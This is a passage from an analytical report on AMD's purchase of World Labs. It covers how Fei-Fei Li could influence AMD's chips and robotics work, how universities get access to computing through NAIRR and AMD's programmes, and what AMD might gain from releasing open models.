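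The size of her effect on AMD's research and products is harder to predict than its timing. It depends mainly on whether AMD's customers start running world models on a large scale and whether robots turn out to need them.

### What AMD has promised

When AMD announced the deal on 28 September 2026, it said World Labs' expertise would help shape its "future technology roadmaps", as Gibson reports, and that the team would continue its own model research. AMD repeated both commitments on 16 November, after the deal closed. In the statement Kwon quotes, Su said the team's research would help set the direction of AMD's hardware, software and systems.

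At the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) on 11 November, Su said an important part of Li's new role would be to invest heavily in robotics research and in relationships with others in the field, according to 雷峰网's transcript. She said AMD already had a fairly large physical-AI research team, but its work was at a very early stage. She did not think any company could do everything alone, and expected start-ups, universities and industrial laboratories each to do different parts.

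AMD was interested in robots before it bought World Labs. Its venture arm cited simulation-based robot learning as one reason for investing in World Labs. It also backed Generative Bionics, an Italian company that makes humanoid robots. By July, AMD had launched a range of physical-AI products alongside its Helios system.

In October, Su visited South Korea and met executives from Samsung and SK Hynix, as well as 13 Korean AI chip and software companies. Kwon reports speculation that she went partly to discuss physical AI, but AMD disclosed no plans for physical AI. The visit can be explained without it, because Samsung and SK Hynix make the memory that AI chips need.

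Hinchliffe connects Li's work with the broader goal of making AMD an AI platform company. To reach that goal, AMD would also need models and tools that developers choose for their own merits.

These commitments include no specific product or deadline. AMD could honour them by paying for a few robotics projects and asking Li's researchers to comment on chip plans, or by designing a GPU for world models.

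### How a finding becomes a product

Suppose Li's team wants a world model to render a large building at 60 frames a second as someone walks through it, storing older views in the CPU's memory until the GPU needs them. In a model like the one in the earlier 4K example, each view takes up about 700 megabytes.

A standard PCIe 5.0 link between the two processors carries about 64 gigabytes a second, so copying one view takes 11 milliseconds. If the user turns a corner and the model needs eight stored views, copying them takes nearly 90 milliseconds, and the next five frames are late.

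The researchers would first record many sessions and measure how long each part of the chip spent waiting for data. The recordings might show the arithmetic circuits idle at every corner, even if the average speed looked fine. The team would then have to check whether other companies' models caused the same delays, because a quirk of Atlas could disappear in its successor.

Next they would look for a software solution. The program could guess where the user was heading and start copying early. It could also compress the stored views. With compression as tight as DeepSeek's, copying eight views would take about 15 milliseconds, which just fits within the time available for one frame but leaves almost none for generating it. AMD could add the best of these routines to ROCm so that other developers could use them.

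If software were not enough, AMD could change the system around the GPU, for instance by connecting each GPU to more CPU memory. A faster link between the CPU and GPU might have to wait for new chips, since both processors have to support it.

The last option is a new circuit in the GPU, such as one that decompresses views as they arrive. Chip architects would simulate it and estimate how much speed it would add and how much space and power it would use. Li's team would have to persuade the GPU division that this was a better use of the space than, for example, more on-chip memory for language models. Engineers would then write the detailed design, check it for errors, lay out the circuits and send the finished layout to a factory. The first chips would come back months later, and any serious fault would mean making them again.

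A simple fix at an early stage removes the need for a harder one later. If predicting the user's path hides the delay, AMD has no reason to use chip space to reduce it. Li's team could therefore do very useful work that never becomes part of a chip.

### The earliest products she could influence

AMD was already deploying the MI455X and Helios when it reported its third-quarter results in early November (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). In January, it had scheduled the next generation, the MI500, for 2027. By November, AMD had also sent its upcoming flagship GPU, which OpenAI's models helped improve, to be manufactured. That GPU is probably part of the MI500 generation, and Li arrived too late to change it much.

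AMD has released a new or updated Instinct GPU roughly once a year since 2023. If it keeps that pace, the MI500's successor will arrive in about 2028. The estimates below also assume that a new GPU architecture takes three to four years to develop.

| What changes | Time needed | Earliest product |
|---|---|---|
| Model code and ROCm | Weeks to months | Instinct GPUs already in use |
| Circuits in reprogrammable chips | Months | Robot and industrial chips already on sale |
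| Servers and cabinets | One to two years | A successor to Helios, in 2027 or 2028 |
| A small part of a planned GPU | About two years | The GPU after the MI500, in about 2028 |
| GPU architecture | Three to four years | A GPU in 2029 or 2030 |

World Labs has already shown how quickly software can improve performance on AMD's chips. It began working with AMD in 2025, and at CES in January 2026 Li said optimisation had made Marble more than four times as fast on AMD's MI325X, according to an October analysis by 雷峰网. The speedup required no change to the chip. AMD did not own World Labs then, so the gain is evidence for working together, not specifically for the takeover.

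Reprogrammable chips are the quickest way to try an idea in hardware because engineers can change their logic after manufacture. Li's team could use them to test a new way of combining camera images on an existing robot. At CoRL, Su said these chips and AMD's other embedded processors already control many industrial robots. Reprogrammable chips use more energy than fixed circuits for heavy arithmetic, so they are better at handling sensors and motors than at running a large world model.

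AMD can also adapt a GPU for one customer without designing a new architecture. In February, it agreed to supply Meta with a custom GPU based on the MI450 architecture and suited to Meta's workloads. The first shipments are due in the second half of 2026. The two companies developed the Helios design together and are aligning their plans for several generations of chips.

Li could ask for a similar variant for world models, perhaps with more 32-bit arithmetic for physical simulation. But customers would have to buy enough of these chips to cover the cost of designing them. Meta, by comparison, agreed to install up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs.

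### Why the effect could be large

AMD's own researchers can tell its engineers about work that a customer might keep secret, including failed methods. That is valuable because world models change quickly. World Labs went from RTFM to the much more capable Atlas in less than a year, so a GPU designed around RTFM would have been out of date long before it went on sale.

The same speed of change could make early information misleading. RTFM was a poor guide to Atlas, which may be just as poor a guide to the models of 2030. Li's researchers would help most if they could identify needs that have lasted through several models, such as generating every frame on time.

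Li could also help AMD recruit. Peter Stone, who chaired the CoRL discussion, said two researchers she had trained, Yuke Zhu and Roberto Martín-Martín, had helped make the conference happen. Roboticists who might ignore a chipmaker may listen to her. But Nvidia has benefited from her teaching too. In 2024, Zhu and Jim Fan, another of her former doctoral students, founded the Nvidia research group that develops its GR00T robot models.

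Nvidia's models are the clearest example of what AMD might build. In January 2025 Nvidia announced Cosmos, a family of open-weight world models that generate video of physical scenes. Developers can use this video to train robots and vehicles. GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, followed in March. One part of the model interprets camera images and a person's instructions, and a second part turns that interpretation into smooth movements.

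To train GR00T, Nvidia used its own simulation tools to generate 780,000 examples of robot movements in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. Adding them to real demonstrations improved the model's performance by 40% in Nvidia's tests. Nvidia also sells GPUs for training and simulation and Jetson computers for the robot itself. A developer who starts with the free models will find it easiest to buy the rest from Nvidia, even though open-weight models can run on other chips.

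World Labs' Atlas gives AMD a rival to Nvidia's Cosmos, and SceniX gives it some of the tools for turning real tasks into simulations. AMD has less to compete with Nvidia's GR00T, because SceniX's policies learned individual tasks, such as plugging in a cable.

Independent analysts saw the purchase mainly as a response to Nvidia. Shrish Pant of the research firm Gartner argued that "AMD can't win just by selling cheaper chips", because Nvidia had won business customers by selling a whole ecosystem. Pant thought World Labs would let AMD offer everything from hardware to ready-made models of the physical world. Parv Sharma of Counterpoint Research expected the purchase to help AMD narrow the software gap, and called physical AI potentially one of the next multi-trillion-dollar opportunities. Both comments appear in *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack* (Singal, 2026).

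Pant's description fits AMD's ambition better than its position at the time. World Labs' published method for moving Marble scenes into a robot simulator relied on two Nvidia programs. The analysts also commented only a day after the announcement, before anyone could see how AMD would use the team. The summary above Singal's article makes a smaller claim, that the deal narrows Nvidia's lead "a little".

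Nvidia's experience also gives little reason to expect physical AI to bring in much money soon. Nvidia had been in the market for more than a decade by the financial year that ended in January 2025, but its automotive and robotics division had sales of only $1.7 billion that year, about 1.3% of the company's $130.5 billion. Physical AI's true share was higher, because the division's figure leaves out the data-centre GPUs that customers bought to train robots and cars.

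### Why the effect could be small

World Labs had about 70 employees when AMD bought it, and AMD had about 28,000 at the end of 2024. A small group can still matter, as Nvidia's cuDNN library shows, but this one has to keep improving its own models, support Marble's users, build up robotics research and advise chip engineers. Most of that work would need the same few specialists.

They may also leave. Investors will pay for experienced world-model researchers, and Yann LeCun had already left Meta to start a company in the field. Li herself stayed at Google for less than two years, which is less time than it takes to design a new GPU. If key people left AMD that early, it would keep their models and code but lose their judgement about what to design for next. 雷峰网 also cites Li's time at Google as a warning, because she could influence the direction of research there but not the business decisions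 that determined what became of it.

AMD has strong commercial reasons to put language models first. Data centres brought in $8.55 billion of its $13.38 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 64%. Su expects that share to reach about 80% in 2027 (박, 2026, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"*). The largest AI customers develop their own models and can tell AMD directly what they need. Meta was already testing early Helios systems in November.

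PCs and games accounted for another $3.72 billion. That leaves about $1.1 billion, or 8%, for AMD's embedded business, which sells chips for machines such as robots, factory equipment and cars. At CoRL, Su valued the physical AI opportunity at hundreds of billions of dollars over the next few years. Most of that would have to come from products and customers AMD does not yet have.

World models could become popular without helping AMD much. Google, whose Genie 3 is one of the best-known interactive world models, designs its own AI chips. If companies like Google provide the biggest services, world models will mostly run on other companies' hardware, even though AMD will have learnt how to serve them.

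### Do robots need world models?

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which are developed from language models. Developers start with a model that has learned to connect pictures with text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. The resulting model takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements.

Google DeepMind's 2023 model RT-2 showed the advantage of starting with language. It had learned about many objects from the web, and could use that knowledge without training on examples of a robot handling each one. In unfamiliar situations, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

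A robot can instead use a world model to predict the results of several possible actions, then choose the one that should bring it closest to its goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot data. Robots using it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down in new surroundings in 65% to 80% of attempts. The two sets of tests used different robots and tasks, so they do not show which approach is better.

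V-JEPA 2 is also a reason to think that world models could succeed without World Labs succeeding. It needs far less computing because it predicts a compressed description of what will happen rather than a detailed picture. Robots might use world models of that kind and never need a GPU that can generate high-resolution frames.

At CoRL, Li did not choose between the approaches. She expected models based on language and images to matter more but did not think they had solved robotics. Her praise for language models is more informative than her doubts, which suited her position because she had just agreed to sell a company built on the idea that language is not enough.

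The field may also move faster than AMD can. Stone said at the same event that papers from the month before the conference used completely different technology from those submitted six months earlier. AMD has to decide on a chip three or four years before roboticists can buy it.

Atlas may have a role whichever approach wins. Li said in her talk, according to 智东西, that Atlas was meant mainly for picturing and simulating the world, so it could supply training scenes even for a robot that runs on a language-based model.

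She also showed why a robot should not rely on Atlas alone to navigate. Given two photographs of Stanford's Main Quad, Atlas invented a plausible courtyard with similar arches. With eight, it reproduced nearly the whole place but left out the university's church, which was not in any of the photographs. With 33, one of which showed the church, it got the scene largely right. Invented details are useful for giving a robot varied places to practise in, but dangerous if the robot uses them to plan a real route.

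Su expected no single model to serve every use. She said the most advanced language models would do well in some jobs, while specialised models would be cheaper, use less power and react faster in others. That view suits AMD, which sells many kinds of chip, but a rough calculation supports part of it.

OpenVLA, a robot model that researchers at Stanford and elsewhere released in 2024, has 7 billion parameters and outputs each movement as seven tokens. With 8-bit parameters, a chip must read about 49 gigabytes per movement. AMD's Ryzen AI Max, a laptop processor that can read 256 gigabytes a second, could therefore generate only about five movements a second, which is slow for catching a falling cup. Newer models avoid this limit by planning many movements at once, but the robot then reacts later to anything unexpected.

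If robots do run mainly on such models, they will need chips with high memory bandwidth and low power use. AMD already knows from its other customers that language models need bandwidth. Li's team would then contribute more through simulation and tests on real robots than through its knowledge of generating images.

### What AMD has done since the deal closed

The most important step so far came on 8 December, when a reorganisation put Li in charge of AMD Research. She no longer has to rely on World Labs' 70 employees alone, but the change of management is not yet evidence that anyone's research has changed.

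World Labs released its technical report on Atlas the same day, after showing Frameboy in November. Both suggest that AMD is letting the team continue its model research, as it promised. The team must have done most of that work before the takeover, so neither is much evidence of what AMD has added.

### What would show that she is changing AMD?

The first evidence of Li's effect on AMD should appear in its software. If her team is having an effect, AMD should be able to publish faster world-model routines in ROCm during 2027, and tests comparing the same model on AMD's and Nvidia's GPUs. Use of those routines by outside developers for their own models would be better evidence than another demonstration by World Labs.

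Atlas should run much faster on AMD's MI450 series even if World Labs had no influence on the chips' design. AMD designed the series before it bought World Labs, and by 雷峰网's figures it has 2.45 times the memory bandwidth of the previous generation and twice its peak speed for 8-bit numbers. ServeTheHome gives a higher figure for bandwidth. This weakens a test proposed by 雷峰网, which argues that if Atlas and Marble speed up on the MI450 series as much as Marble did on the MI325X, that will show that models can shape chips.

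A feature that language-model companies had no reason to request, such as ray-tracing circuits in an Instinct GPU, would be more convincing if AMD also said which workload it was for. Its absence from the MI500 would mean very little, since such a feature could hardly appear before 2028.

The size of the team's training runs will show sooner how much AMD is willing to spend. AMD trained Instella on 128 Instinct GPUs, so training World Labs' next large model on thousands of them would be a serious commitment.

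In robotics, the best sign of Li's influence would be a robot maker that trained, simulated and ran its machines entirely on AMD's products, without Nvidia's simulation software. Several partnerships but no working robots would suggest that her influence was more modest, as would the departure of Johnson, Mildenhall or Li herself before the first chip they could have influenced goes on sale.

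## What could universities and open-model developers gain?

Universities could get more computing time from Li's move to AMD, and developers could get world models that they can run and modify themselves. Both are still general promises. The open models may be more valuable, because a university team can do important work with a few dozen GPUs if it starts from an already trained model.

### What Li and Su said in Austin

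According to 雷峰网's transcript, Li said at CoRL in November that failing to give the public sector enough resources was one of the greatest mistakes of the most important moment in history. She mainly meant researchers at universities and non-profit organisations. She argued that innovation begins with their curiosity-driven work and that universities train the people companies later hire. She also wanted researchers outside the companies to test AI models and explain the results to the public and the government.

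Su agreed completely. She said AMD was building gigawatts of computing capacity, and that reserving part of it for universities and long-term research was part of the company's job. But she said demand far exceeded supply, so AMD could probably sell any GPU it gave to a university. Su did not mention an amount, a programme or a date, and AMD does not appear to have announced any since.

Even one per cent of a single gigawatt would be large by university standards. That is 10 megawatts, enough to run 5,000 GPUs if each needed 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. However, AMD sells most of its chips to companies such as Meta and OpenAI, which decide how to use them. To keep Su's promise, AMD would have to hold some chips back, pay a cloud company for time on them, or persuade its customers to share.

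### How far behind are universities?

In early 2024 Stanford's language-processing group had 68 GPUs, while Meta planned to own 350,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of that year. Researchers can apply to use national machines, which are much larger than any single laboratory's. NAIRR Pilot (2025) lists five American systems with 1,360 H100-generation GPUs in total. For comparison, AMD (2025) said Oracle would offer its cloud customers clusters of up to 131,072 MI355X GPUs.

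| Computer or training run | GPUs |
|---|---:|
| Five national research systems combined | 1,360 |
| DeepSeek's training of V3 | 2,048 |
| Meta's training of the largest Llama 3.1 model | More than 16,000 |
| Largest AMD cluster planned by Oracle | 131,072 |

These GPUs differ in speed, and many research teams share the national systems. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train V3. The same job would occupy all 1,360 research GPUs for nearly three months.

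Much academic research needs far less computing power. OpenVLA, a robot model from Stanford and elsewhere, took two weeks to train on 64 Nvidia A100 GPUs. The shortage is worse for researchers who want to study how large models learn, since they may have to train one from scratch, and for anyone who wants to build a rival to Atlas.

### The National AI Research Resource

Li has spent years campaigning for a public solution to this problem. In 2020 she and John Etchemendy, her co-director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, called for a national research cloud. She then served on the federal task force that designed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computers, data and AI models for American researchers. In January 2023 the task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years.

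The National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds much of America's university research, launched a pilot version a year later. It combines time on federally funded supercomputers with donations from companies. AMD was a launch partner and promised hardware, software and expertise, according to NSF. Researchers can also use less common AI chips, such as those from Cerebras, and get credits for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026) explains.

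Donations of computing time can sound larger than they are. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park promised one million H100 GPU-hours. That equals 114 GPUs running continuously for a year, or a little over a third of the GPU-hours DeepSeek used for V3. It could support many small projects but few large ones.

Researchers apply with a proposal of up to three pages that explains the project and how much computing it needs. Requests that arrive by the 15th of a month usually get a decision by the end of the next month, according to NAIRR Pilot's 2024 *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the chosen machine is too busy, staff can move an approved project to another one. The pilot does not pay salaries, so applicants need other funding for those.

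*NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article by Granted, which sells grant-writing software, says a start-up allocation lasts about three months and a full one about a year. A few selected teams can apply for much more, with access to thousands of Nvidia's newer GB200 GPUs. Researchers must publish their results and publicly release what they produce, which rules out secret commercial work.

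*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. It also reports that in September 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up a permanent operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two centres will run a single website for applications, help users and coordinate the organisations that supply computers.

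The award comes to $7 million a year, compared with the $433 million a year that the task force recommended, though the two figures cover different things. The award pays for running the service, not for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so NAIRR still depends on computers that other programmes buy or companies donate. A better website will help more people apply but will not shorten the wait for GPUs.

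NAIRR also had no law of its own when NSF made the award. The CREATE AI Act would provide one, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026. By mid-September, however, the full House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House then left Washington until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*).

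Without such a law, NSF can shrink or end NAIRR more easily if money runs short, and its budget may be cut. The agency received $8.75 billion for 2026. President Trump requested $4 billion for 2027, and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural-science societies. Even if Congress passes the CREATE AI Act, it will have to fund NAIRR each year.

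### What AMD already offers universities

AMD runs a computing cluster for researchers at universities, non-profit organisations and government laboratories. It accepts proposals every quarter and gives successful applicants access for up to a year. Projects must be open source, according to AMD's *About the AI & HPC Cluster*.

The cluster has at least 152 Instinct GPUs, based on the machines listed in AMD's *Node-Hour Estimates*. More than half are MI250s, which date from 2021, and 72 are from the newer MI300 and MI350 families. A researcher could use the cluster to adapt an existing model or test whether a program works on AMD hardware. But training a model like V3 would take the whole cluster more than two years, even if every GPU were as fast as the ones DeepSeek used.

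AMD's largest announced commitment to a country's research is in the United Kingdom. In June, AMD (2026) said it planned to invest up to £2 billion there over five years, including work with Imperial College London. It did not say how much would go to universities. The same announcement featured Zenith, a supercomputer that the University of Cambridge designed and runs with AMD and Dell technology. AMD is a supplier to Zenith rather than a donor, because the British government is paying for it.

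AMD's agreement with the University of Oxford in August is the closest it has come to the kind of support Su described. AMD would "explore" providing up to £5 million of computing over 18 months to BOLD, a laboratory of researchers from Oxford, Imperial and University College London, according to *AMD supports frontier AI research with University of Oxford* (Sencicle, 2026). At $3 per GPU-hour and $1.30 to the pound, £5 million would rent about 165 GPUs around the clock for that period. BOLD could use them to train several models the size of OpenVLA, but the wording does not oblige AMD to provide any computing.

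AMD started all these programmes before Li joined. She could expand them, and a reserved share of even one large cluster would provide more computing power than all of them.

Time on AMD's GPUs is also less useful to a laboratory whose code runs only on Nvidia's, because someone has to adapt the code first. AMD gains if students do that work, because they learn ROCm, may fix faults in it, and can take the skill to their next employer.

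Many developers of open models cannot use these programmes. AMD's cluster is not for commercial companies, and NAIRR accepts start-ups only if they have federal grants. Independent developers can rent GPUs through the AMD Developer Cloud, which became widely available in 2025. They would gain more from free models than from Su's promise to universities.

### What counts as open?

When it announced the takeover, World Labs said it and AMD were committed to an "open AI ecosystem" that would include hardware, software, platforms and "widely accessible open models". It did not name the models or say what developers would be allowed to do with them. "Open" can refer to the software, the model's parameters or the data used to train it, and each is useful for different things.

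ROCm is open-source software, so anyone can read, correct and adapt the code. A university group could use it to study how a compiler prepares a neural network for a GPU. But ROCm contains no trained model, and someone who wants to generate a three-dimensional room still needs one.

Open weights, also called open parameters, let researchers train an existing model further for a new task instead of starting from scratch. OpenVLA, for example, builds on a language model from Meta's Llama 2 family, which Meta had trained for about 184,000 GPU-hours. Teaching it to control robots took another 21,500 GPU-hours, less than an eighth as much.

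Open data is publicly available training material. Researchers can use it to check what a model has learned from, look for errors, or train a different model. Li's ImageNet, which made the 2012 breakthrough possible, is one of the best examples.

AMD's small Instella model is at least partly open in all three ways, but its licence allows only research use, so a start-up cannot build a product on it.

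World Labs has been more open with tools than with its main models. Spark, its program for displaying splats in a web browser, is open source. Developers can use Marble through a website or a programming interface and can download the scenes it makes, but not the model itself. The technical report on Atlas can help other researchers understand its methods, although they would still need data and a lot of computing power to build their own version.

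Atlas would be a valuable open-weight release. Its 14 billion parameters would take up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits each and fit easily in the memory of one data-centre GPU. A robotics laboratory could run Atlas overnight to generate practice scenes, or train it further on pictures of hospitals or farms.

Open parameters would also make experiments easier to repeat. A company can change or withdraw an online service at any time, whereas a researcher who has downloaded a model can test the same version years later. This would help with the independent testing Li called for in Austin.

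### Why would a chipmaker give models away?

People use models and chips together, so when one becomes cheaper, demand for the other usually rises. A robot maker that gets a world model for free can spend more on running it, and some of that money may go to AMD.

World Labs has more reason to publish its models under AMD than it did as an independent company. When it was independent, it needed people to pay for its models, and publishing the parameters would have let competitors offer the same service. AMD makes its money from hardware, so it can afford to lose Marble's subscription income if free models help it sell more GPUs.

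However, a free model also runs on other companies' chips. Nvidia sells far more AI chips than AMD, so it could gain more from a free Atlas than AMD does. AMD can benefit more by making the model run especially well on Instinct GPUs at release. It could also keep the best version for its own customers, but that would make the promise of openness less valuable.

Nvidia already uses this strategy with its Cosmos and GR00T models. It has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where AMD published Instella. AMD may therefore end up distributing its free models through its main competitor's website.

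If AMD and its competitor both publish world models to attract customers, a small robotics company can choose between them without paying for either. But AMD might lose interest in giving models away if they stop helping it sell chips. Developers could keep using the versions they had downloaded, if the licence allowed it, but they might not get new ones.

### Li's job at Stanford

Li is still a professor at Stanford, and Hinchliffe's article lists her Stanford title alongside her AMD one. In Austin, she said she and her colleagues had spent the past two weeks reviewing the results of the BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest from her Stanford group in which simulated robots do household tasks.

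Li's two jobs create a possible conflict of interest. When she asks the government to pay for more university computing, she is now asking it to buy something her employer sells. Zenith is an example of how public research spending can become revenue for AMD. She presumably also owns AMD shares from the sale of World Labs, though even a large university programme would add little to AMD's revenue.

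Li was already making this argument in 2020, four years before she co-founded World Labs, which is good evidence that she did not adopt it to help AMD. More public spending would not necessarily favour AMD, since all five research systems in the comparison above use Nvidia GPUs.

The conflict is more serious when a decision involves a choice between chipmakers. Li might advise an agency on what hardware to buy, for example, or help Stanford choose its next cluster. Even BEHAVIOR could create a conflict, because her group built its simulator on Nvidia's Omniverse software. Making the simulator work on AMD's GPUs would give researchers more choice, but it would also help her employer.

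Universities usually deal with such conflicts by requiring professors to disclose outside interests and stay out of certain decisions. Stanford's general rules also prevent full-time professors from taking significant management jobs elsewhere unless they are on leave, as Li was when she worked at Google. World Labs' announcement of the takeover describes her position at AMD but does not mention Stanford or how she will keep the two roles separate.
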